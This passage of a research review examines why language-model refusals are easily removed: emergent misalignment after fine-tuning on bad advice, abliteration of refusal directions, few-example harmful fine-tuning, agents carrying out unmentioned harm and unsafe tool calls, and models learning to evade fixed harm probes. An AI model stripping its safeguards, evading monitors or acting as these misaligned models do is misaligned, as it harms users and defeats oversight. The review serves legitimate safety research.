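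An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the subject of the training data. Pruning lowered the rate of such answers in all three models and for all three training sets. In most cases, pruning weights found with one training set also reduced the misalignment that another caused. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data about as well as unpruned ones, so pruning limited how far the behavior spread to other subjects.

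According to the paper's main text, pruning the weights behind harmful answers didn't reduce emergent misalignment, but the detailed results show occasional reductions, far smaller than those from pruning the other set. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect.

If a single disposition produced both kinds of harm, weakening one should have weakened the other, so this is evidence for two dispositions. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the researchers chose the second set of weights using answers like those in the training data, which gave it an advantage. In six of the nine combinations of model and training set, its cutoff also selected 1.4 to 2.5 times as many weights as the first set's. And fine-tuning on bad advice may have repaired the first kind of damage, as fine-tuning on harmful examples largely did.

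The experiment also concerns the ability to write harmful answers rather than refusal. A more direct test of the premise would be to prune the refusal weights and ask the model ordinary questions, without first training it on bad advice.

### One tendency or several

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as a return to how the model behaved before developers aligned it. Among three Qwen models it compared, the aligned one gave a harmful answer a very low probability, while the pretrained and misaligned ones gave it similarly high probabilities. If this explanation is right, models could lose refusals and become misaligned for the same reason, which is that fine-tuning undoes their earlier alignment.

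But this comparison used a single question and answer, and any training that makes harmful text more probable could produce the same pattern. The explanation also does not easily account for the GPT-4o version that never learned to refuse. If safety training alone prevented broad misconduct, that model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. But it had been trained as a helpful assistant, so erosion of that training could still be part of the explanation.

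Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether emergent misalignment reflects a general disposition. They measured how far each test prompt was from the center of the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misconduct was −0.73, where −1 would mean that misconduct always fell as distance grew. They also found no misalignment direction that carried over between misaligned models.

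On this view, a model learns to behave badly on prompts that resemble its training data, and the behavior weakens as prompts become less similar. That would fit the OpenAI model that produced, without being asked, the kinds of content it had learned to supply on request. It fits less well with two other findings. Orgad and colleagues found weights that matter across training sets, and a feature in GPT-4o's activations separated all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models from the aligned ones. The view and these findings could both be true if different kinds of bad advice change the same part of the network, and the training data determines which prompts bring out the change.

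*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight behaviors in eight open-weight models, using 13 training sets, and found that models with the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in different ways. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had already found that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. A model that lost its refusals could therefore get worse in one respect and stay the same in others, and an average might not show the change.

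### Stock market bets after abliteration

Abliteration removes refusals without teaching a model harmful answers, so changes in its other behavior are easier to interpret. The fullest test so far is the betting study, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a July 2026 draft by an independent researcher. It compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model. Each of the four models played a fund's research director and, for each of 18 weeks, predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. Each model made each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. All four read the same analysts' briefs and debate transcripts.

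The original models never refused the task, so abliteration can't have revealed opinions that refusals had been hiding. The table shows what changed, and its last two rows count words in a sentence each model had to write arguing against its own decision.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Bets on a rise, in weeks when the market fell | +9.0 points | +10.3 points |
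| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Choice of the shortest time horizon, one week | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words of concession, such as "although", per 100 | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

The extra optimism also appeared in weeks when prices fell, so the rising market of that period doesn't explain it. The change in confidence is harder to explain, because Gemma became slightly less confident. If abliteration simply made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident. Gemma was no less decisive, however, since repeated decisions about the same stock agreed 91% to 95% of the time in all four models.

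The increase in optimism was the only result that confirmed a preregistered prediction. The researcher also predicted that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer, but such confidence hardly occurred in any model. The researcher finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run. The study used one task, in Polish, and both abliterated models came from the same publisher. It also didn't test a model with an equally large edit unrelated to refusal, so other edits might have shifted the bets too.

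The increase in bets on rising prices is evidence that removing refusals can change unrelated decisions, which counts against the idea that refusal is a completely separate layer. We can learn little from it about harm aversion, because betting on rising prices more often doesn't show that a model is more willing to hurt anyone.

### Agents that use tools

Ordinary questions are a weak test of harm aversion, because the most helpful answer is usually also harmless. A model may recommend freelance work because it is good advice, whether or not the model is averse to harm. A stronger test is a task that the model can finish only by causing harm the user hasn't mentioned. For example, a user might ask an agent to empty a folder, and the agent might see from a note on the screen that the folder holds the only copy of a clinic's records.

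*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents that hadn't lost their refusals, using tasks in which the harm was visible only on the screen. The open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks without extended reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. They also completed nearly all the harmless versions of the tasks, so they weren't acting at random. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the general-purpose models carried out the harm 1.1% to 22.0% of the time. GPT-6.1-sol did much better than the rest, causing the harm in 3.6% of tasks while still completing 83.6% of the harmless ones.

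The harm was the same whether or not the user mentioned it, so most of these agents seem to have responded more to the instruction than to the consequences. Agents did better with reasoning, which suggests that some failures happened because the agent had not worked out what would happen. If an agent already ignores harm that nobody mentions, removing its refusals may change little, but only because it had little aversion to causing harm in the first place.

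Tests of agents without refusals have mostly used openly harmful requests. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), the original model refused all 28 harmful tasks in a chat, but with tools it refused only seven and completed 18. After researchers removed its refusal direction, it completed 26. Its performance on harmless tasks dropped slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The edited agent was more obedient, but nobody tested whether it also did harm its user hadn't requested.

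Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tried a similar edit on five models with tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. They checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or bypassing a required approval. Even before the edit, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, which may explain part of the gap.

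The edit often failed to remove refusals. It raised Qwen's refusal rate in chat from 78% to 94%, and Gemma produced garbled text after the edit. Only the direction for Command R 7B passed a standard check that removing it would leave harmless behavior mostly unchanged. That model's refusal rate in chat fell from 68% to 33%. When given tools and 200 harmful requests, it made unsafe calls for 18% of the requests, up from 12%. But it also called tools more often, for 23% of requests instead of 13.5%, and the share of its calls that were unsafe fell from 89% to 78%.

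The edit therefore made Command R more willing to act without making its actions worse on average. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly affects whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. This supports the view of refusal as a thin layer, but the test covered only single calls that were never executed, and all of the requests were harmful. To find out what else refusal affects, researchers could run original and abliterated agents on tasks like those in *SEAM*. The original model would need to be one that usually avoids the harm, because otherwise there would be little for the edit to change.

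### How easily wider conduct changes

Evidence that a model's ordinary conduct mostly survives the loss of refusals doesn't show that this conduct is hard to change. Ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, but causing wider misconduct may take more. Wang and colleagues trained on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was wrong, or once 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was insecure. The correct examples counteract the bad ones, so training on bad examples alone might cause misalignment with far fewer.

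Fewer harmful examples seem to have been enough in Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They trained a four-billion-weight Gemma model on racist comments about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated everyday pictures. A judge model rated misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average rose from 1.37 to 39.12 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. If the training set stayed at 1,500 examples, about 150 of them were harmful.

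This figure needs checking because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different run, in which all the data was harmful but training adjusted fewer weights. That run scored only 1.19 on questions without pictures. All the training examples had pictures, so the misconduct may have spread only to fairly similar prompts, as Li and colleagues would predict.

A small amount of further fine-tuning can also restore good behavior. After fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

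The two readings are therefore compatible. Refusal may be a thin layer whose loss leaves most other conduct intact, and that other conduct may also change after a few hundred or a few thousand bad examples. Removing refusal still appears to take less training than changing other conduct, which could matter because it would suggest that ordinary good conduct has more support in the network than refusal does. To measure the difference, researchers could train copies of one model on increasing numbers of purely bad examples. In one series the user would ask for harm, and in the other the model would cause it unasked. They could then test every copy on both harmful requests and ordinary tasks to see how much training each kind of conduct withstands.

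## Why refusals give way first: theory and tests of it

A common explanation is that models learn refusals and knowledge under different conditions. A model learns to refuse late in training, from comparatively little data, and few of its other predictions depend on refusing. It learns about subjects such as poisons and contracts early, from an enormous amount of text, and uses that knowledge all the time. If these differences fully explain why refusals are easier to remove, then a fact taught as late and as briefly as refusals should be just as easy to remove. It should also be as hard to remove a refusal as it is to remove knowledge of chemistry, if the refusal was taught as early and as widely.

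The rival explanation is that values are easier to remove than facts, however a model learns them. A model that lost the knowledge that chlorine is toxic would make mistakes about swimming pools, cleaning products and the First World War, but it could still get all of these right if it lost only the value it places on preventing chlorine poisoning. Both explanations assume that something is harder to remove when more of what the model has learned depends on it. They disagree about whether earlier or broader training could make as much depend on a value as on a fact.

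### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers to 300 test prompts as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

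Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples contained a toxic or malicious request, each paired with an answer that at least partly refused and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Without a comparison model trained on the other 987 examples, it's hard to say how much the 13 refusals contributed.

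*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies only partly support the hypothesis, because they show that simple methods can align a model to some degree but not how much of its alignment is superficial. Something learned quickly also doesn't have to be lost quickly, since a person can learn a friend's name in a second and remember it for life.

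The hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and critics have objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make it precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model's weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

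C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, and all of these count toward its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers built short programs and measured them, which gives an upper limit. They tested math, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained could take gigabytes. Later training shortened the program needed for those results by several orders of magnitude.

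Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test safety, but their measure is easy to apply to refusals. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a refusal direction takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and removing it takes only a few more lines of code. The directions that undo the unlearning method RMU take up roughly 260 kilobytes for 32 layers, so by this measure too, shallowness isn't specific to values.

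The measure is less informative about how firmly a model holds a fact, because it scores only the program's answers. A very short program could replace every answer about biology with noise without removing the knowledge of biology from the model's weights.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models lose the effects of late training because they tend to return to what they learned from their larger datasets. They call this tendency elasticity.

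They treat a language model as a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore also compresses it well. The theory then considers one model trained on three datasets together: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for safety training and D₃ for later fine-tuning. The probability it gives to a text is an average, weighted by the size of each dataset:

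p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Let k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is very small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalized compression rates of the pretraining and safety data. The main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl > 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues read a rise in γ as a worse fit. On that reading, new data worsens the model's fit to both older datasets, but worsens its fit to the safety data about k times as fast. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger, the safety data suffers roughly 100,000 times more.

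They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. A dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in the model's fit corresponds to the stretch.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent, that the model captures texts only up to a certain length, and that the probabilities of texts in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main theoretical limitation.

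There is a more basic problem, which is that the two rates can't both rise. A model fitted to D₁ and D₂ together already compresses the pair as well as it can. A tiny amount of other data can't change their combined code length to first order, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley hardly changes one's height. Weighting the two rates by the size of their datasets gives

k · dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = 0, at l = 0

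If the fit to one dataset gets worse, the fit to the other must improve. The proof doesn't account for this because it drops a term as large as the one it keeps. Restoring that term leaves the factor of k unchanged, so the fit to the smaller dataset does change k times as fast as the fit to the larger one. But under the paper's assumptions, fine-tuning on unrelated text slightly improves the fit to the safety data, because it makes the pretraining data a little less dominant.

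The theory also leaves out the order of training. Suppose safety training contains 1,000 refusals and an attacker adds ten harmful examples. The theory treats these as one dataset, in which 99% of the answers to harmful requests are still refusals, so it predicts that the model will keep refusing. Real attacks with ten examples work because those examples come last. Even a corrected theorem would account only for the amount of data, not for when the model was trained on it.

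Elasticity still fits much of the evidence as an informal idea. It would explain why unlearning, which, like safety training, is brief and comes late in training, is easy to reverse. It could also explain why training on a single refusal restores a model's refusals after an attack, since the original safety training was much larger than the attack's hundred harmful examples.

### Testing elasticity

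The experiments by Ji and colleagues don't depend on the theorem. In one experiment, they fine-tuned pretrained Llama models and saved three versions during training. They collected answers from each version, then trained the versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. In one comparison, using Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 when the later version trained on the earlier one's answers and 0.202 in the reverse direction. The smallest gap was between 0.1719 and 0.1721.

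They conclude that going back is easier than going forward. However, the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are:

loss = unpredictability of the answers + mismatch between the model and the answers

If earlier versions write more predictable text, training on their answers gives a lower loss even when the mismatch is the same. To rule this out, the researchers would need to subtract each version's loss on its own answers.

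Their other main experiment is more informative. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and unfavorable movie reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse than those trained on fewer. The decline then leveled off.

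A model that starts higher has further to fall, so the faster drop isn't surprising by itself. It's harder to explain why the models that started higher ended up lower. According to the theory of elasticity, they had moved further from their pretrained state and therefore reverted more strongly. The leveling off is weaker evidence for the theory, because it could mean either that the models had returned to their pretrained state, as Ji and colleagues believe, or that they had learned most of what they could from the negative examples.

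The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining text. It also appeared in a model with 72 billion weights. The growth with pretraining favors the main explanation, since more pretraining should strengthen a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. But the amount of pretraining also affects how quickly a model learns anything new, including the negative examples.

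Ji and colleagues also reversed the order for movie reviews, teaching the models to write unfavorable ones first and favorable ones afterwards. Late training was easy to undo in both orders, so the reason isn't that it taught something good. The experiment doesn't compare values with facts, though, because a review's tone is neither. They could have added a group of models trained on 10,000 invented facts and then on contradictory ones.

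### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration. It has one number h that measures how harmful a request appears, and it refuses when w times h exceeds a threshold b. The model also uses h for many other predictions, such as whether a news story will mention victims or a court case, but it uses w only for refusal.

Let h = 2 for a harmful request and h = 0 for a harmless one, and let w = 3 and b = 3. The harmful request gives w·h = 6, so the model refuses. To train this model, we need a probability instead of a yes or no:

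p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h − b))

We now train it to comply with the harmful request. The loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is p·h. We hold h fixed at 2 for now, so with a step size of 0.5, each update lowers w by 0.5·p·2 = p.

| Updates | h | w | w·h | Probability of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 4.09 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 40% |
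| 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 23% |

After two updates, w·h is below 3 and the model no longer refuses, though it still represents the request as just as harmful as before. One update toward refusing then raises w from 0.90 to 1.67, which brings w·h back up to 3.33, and the model refuses again. One example is enough because h never changed.

But a real network has to compute h, and training could change that computation too. The slope of the loss with respect to h is p·w, or 2.86 at the start, while the slope with respect to w is 1.91. Training therefore pushes harder on h than on w, so something else must keep h from changing.

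Suppose the new training text also contains n other predictions that work best when h = 2, and each adds a penalty of ½(h − 2)² to the loss. If w stays at 3 and only h changes, the loss for n = 1 is lowest at about h = 0.84. This makes w·h 2.53, and the model stops refusing because it no longer detects much harm. With n = 100, the loss is lowest at about h = 1.97, which has almost no effect on refusal, so training can end refusals only by changing w.

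The arithmetic assumes that the new training data includes the other predictions that need h. Those predictions don't protect h if the model made them only during pretraining. A harmful answer about malware uses much of what a model knows about programming but may make little use of the fact that malware hurts people. So attacks might damage harm recognition more than they damage technical knowledge, which would fit the lower harm ratings after the one-request attack.

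The toy model also leaves open what h represents. Every number above would be the same if h measured how alarming a request sounds instead of what would happen.

### Comparing real models with the toy

In the toy model, refusals are easy to remove because nothing in the new training data depends on w. Adding examples that do depend on it should protect refusals. Tian and colleagues, who found that models still encoded harmfulness after an attack, built such a defense. While fine-tuning the model on a customer's data, the provider also trains it on eight fixed requests of its own. The defense keeps the model's predictions for the start of the answer close to the original ones and trains it to complete the whole refusal. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The models wrongly refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that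 sounded dangerous.

This fits the main explanation, but it is also consistent with the rival one, because a value with no natural support might still survive if someone supports it artificially during every round of training. The defense works only when the provider controls the training, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

Asif and Amiri found that ten harmful examples weakened the signal along a model's refusal directions. This fits the toy model if those directions carry the decision to refuse, which corresponds to w·h and shrinks while the harm signal stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately gives some support to this reading.

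Asif and Amiri also tested whether the change along these directions matters by fine-tuning models on ordinary tasks with a penalty for changing activations along them. These models were about as safe as the originals and still performed well on the tasks. This is better evidence than the earlier measurements, which only showed that the signal and the refusals declined together. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the loss of refusals, because the training interferes with particular directions.

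The strongest test of whether a harm signal is hard to remove would be to train directly against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) comes close, using probes to train models to stop giving harmful answers. The model wrote answers, the probes scored its activations for signs of harm, and training pushed the activations toward what the probes scored as harmless.

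When the probes stayed fixed, the model learned to evade them. The training loss fell to zero, but the model's harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes, the model became much less harmful. In both cases, a new probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless text. For a Llama model, such a probe ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one 89% of the time before training and 87% to 90% of the time afterwards.

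So the model kept information about harm even though training had pushed against one way of reading it. The toy model predicts this when many other predictions depend on h. The training also penalized changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions, which would have helped preserve the information. As in earlier probe studies, vocabulary may account for part of the result.

### Safety from pretraining

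The two explanations make different predictions about values learned early and facts learned late:

| What the model learns | If the conditions of learning matter | If values are inherently easier to remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value, throughout pretraining | hard to remove | easy to remove |
| A fact, late and from little data | easy to remove | hard to remove |

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models on human preferences during pretraining. Their most successful method labeled each piece of pretraining text as good or bad, then had the finished model continue text labeled good. This reduced unwanted content, such as insults and personal information, by up to a factor of ten, and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. The result is only indirect evidence for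 the main explanation, because the researchers tested the models with adversarial prompts, which don't show how much training it would take to change a model's behavior.

*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, came closer in 2025. They filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it with explanations of the dangers, and added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. When they fine-tuned their models on harmless data, safety from pretraining held up better than safety added only after pretraining, as the main explanation predicts. But filtering out harmful text may also leave a model with less knowledge of how to cause harm, so a low rate of harmful answers could reflect missing knowledge as well as a lasting value.

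In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added more pretraining documents in which AI systems behave well, which lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. The result also favors the main explanation, since documents about AI behavior wouldn't remove knowledge of weapons or fraud. It shows that the tendency lasts under ordinary conditions, but the later training wasn't an attack, so it doesn't show that the tendency is hard to remove.

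For a stricter test, researchers could train two models on the same examples of refusals, one during pretraining and the other afterwards. They would then fine-tune both on harmful examples and count how many it takes before each model answers half of harmful requests. They would also train a third model on the refusals in both stages, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the total amount.

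### Facts taught late

Deeb and Roger tried to recover unlearned facts and found that facts from later fine-tuning had been easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This supports the main explanation, because the two sets of facts differed only in how the model had learned them. Hu and colleagues found that an unlearned pair of names was easier to recover the more often the model had originally seen it, which also supports the explanation.

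*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) complicated this picture. The study fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, then tested how deeply the models believed it. The models often applied the claim in related tasks and kept to it when challenged, and their activations represented it much as they represented true statements. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more fragile.

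So learning something late doesn't necessarily make it shallow. The documents presented each claim in many contexts, which may have led the model to use it in many predictions. A claim that contradicts basic knowledge would instead conflict with many of the model's predictions. This supports the part of the main explanation about what else depends on a belief, and counts against the part about when the model learned it.

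It also fits the rival explanation, that facts last even when a model learns them late. Researchers could test this by implanting a value in the same way, using equally many and equally varied documents about an assistant that avoids some harmless act, such as recommending a certain brand of tea. They would then measure how much contrary training it takes to remove the preference, and how much it takes to remove an implanted fact about the same brand.

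### Training meant to resist tampering

If refusals are fragile only because of how models learn them, a better training method might make them last. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. In their tests, the safeguards withstood a wide range of attacks.

Later that year, a team led by Xiangyu Qi examined TAR and a related method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the evaluation, sometimes only a different random seed, could make the safeguards fail. The models had apparently become resistant to particular attacks but not to retraining in general.

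TAR's safeguard against recovering knowledge about weapons was also fragile, so this failure doesn't show that values are inherently fragile. Both kinds of safeguard came from relatively brief training on a finished model. Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining was much more durable, though it removes knowledge and doesn't instill a value. Together, these results slightly favor the main explanation.

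### Safety that harmless data removed

The probe study also includes a relevant fine-tuning attack. The researchers removed refusals from Llama 3 8B Instruct by abliteration, then used their probes to make the edited model safe again, training a small adapter for at most 50 steps. They fine-tuned this model and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 400 conversations, varying the share that was harmful. The table gives each model's average StrongREJECT score on 40 harmful requests over three runs. The probe-trained model shown is the version trained against 16 continuously updated probes.

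| Model | Before | Only harmless data | 20% harmful | 100% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe-trained model | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The two models started out about equally safe, but fine-tuning on harmless data alone made the probe-trained model answer most harmful requests. The three other probe-trained versions lost their safety in the same way, with one going from 0.08 to 0.91.

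Both models had learned to avoid harmful answers, so the idea that values are easier to remove than facts can't explain why they responded differently. The amount of training might explain it, because Llama's safety training used far more data than the probe study did. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* suggests that further fine-tuning overrode the small adapter, but doesn't test this. Elasticity would give a similar explanation, in which the probe-trained model returned to its earlier state of complying with harmful requests.

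The way the model avoided harm could also explain the result. It almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. In other answers, it only appeared to comply or broke down into repetition. Fine-tuning on four hundred ordinary conversations could have repaired its disrupted ability to answer questions, including harmful ones, without removing a value.

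The amount of training explains the results with harmful data less well. With 20% harmful conversations, the original Llama became more harmful than the probe-trained model, despite having had much more safety training. This resembles Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more positive training ended up worse after negative training. Oddly, the probe-trained model also became more harmful with no harmful data (0.83) than with only harmful data (0.75). Scores varied widely and there were only 40 test requests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

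The probe-trained model resisted abliteration but not ordinary fine-tuning. Abliteration raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the probe-trained model's score only from 0.13 to 0.17. The probe-trained model rarely refused explicitly, so an edit designed to remove refusals had little effect. Safety can therefore be spread out enough to survive the removal of a refusal direction and still be learned too weakly to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

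To find out why the two models differed, the researchers could train the abliterated Llama to refuse using ordinary examples of refusals and a similar amount of training. If training on harmless data also removed those refusals, the likely cause would be the amount of training or the earlier compliant state. If the refusals survived, the probe-trained model's strange way of avoiding harm would be a better explanation.

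### Whether reasons make refusals last

Many developers now train models on the reasons for refusing as well as on refusals. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. This made the model more resistant to adversarial prompts, but that result doesn't show whether it would keep refusing after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The 13 refusals in *LIMA* also came with explanations, but the paper tested only how the model answered, not how long its refusals would last.

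The toy model suggests that teaching a language model reasons for refusing might not help much. The model could learn to work out exactly who would be hurt, which would make h more accurate, but it would still need a link from "someone would be hurt" to "so I won't help". A few examples could weaken that link as easily as before. The link should last longer if the model also uses it for other behaviors, such as adding warnings, choosing the safer of two plans, or asking before it deletes a file. Fine-tuning that required any of these behaviors would then help preserve refusals too.

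Researchers could test this by training four copies of a model to refuse the same harmful requests. The first would learn short refusals, and the second would learn refusals that describe the consequences. The third would learn refusals as long as the second's that only cite a rule, because length alone might change how fast refusals fade. The fourth would learn the same explanations as the second, but also use them in ordinary tasks where it has to prevent some harm. All four would then go through the same harmful fine-tuning. If the second copy's refusals outlasted the third's, the content of the reasons would matter. If only the fourth's lasted longer, the important factor would be how widely the model uses the explanations.
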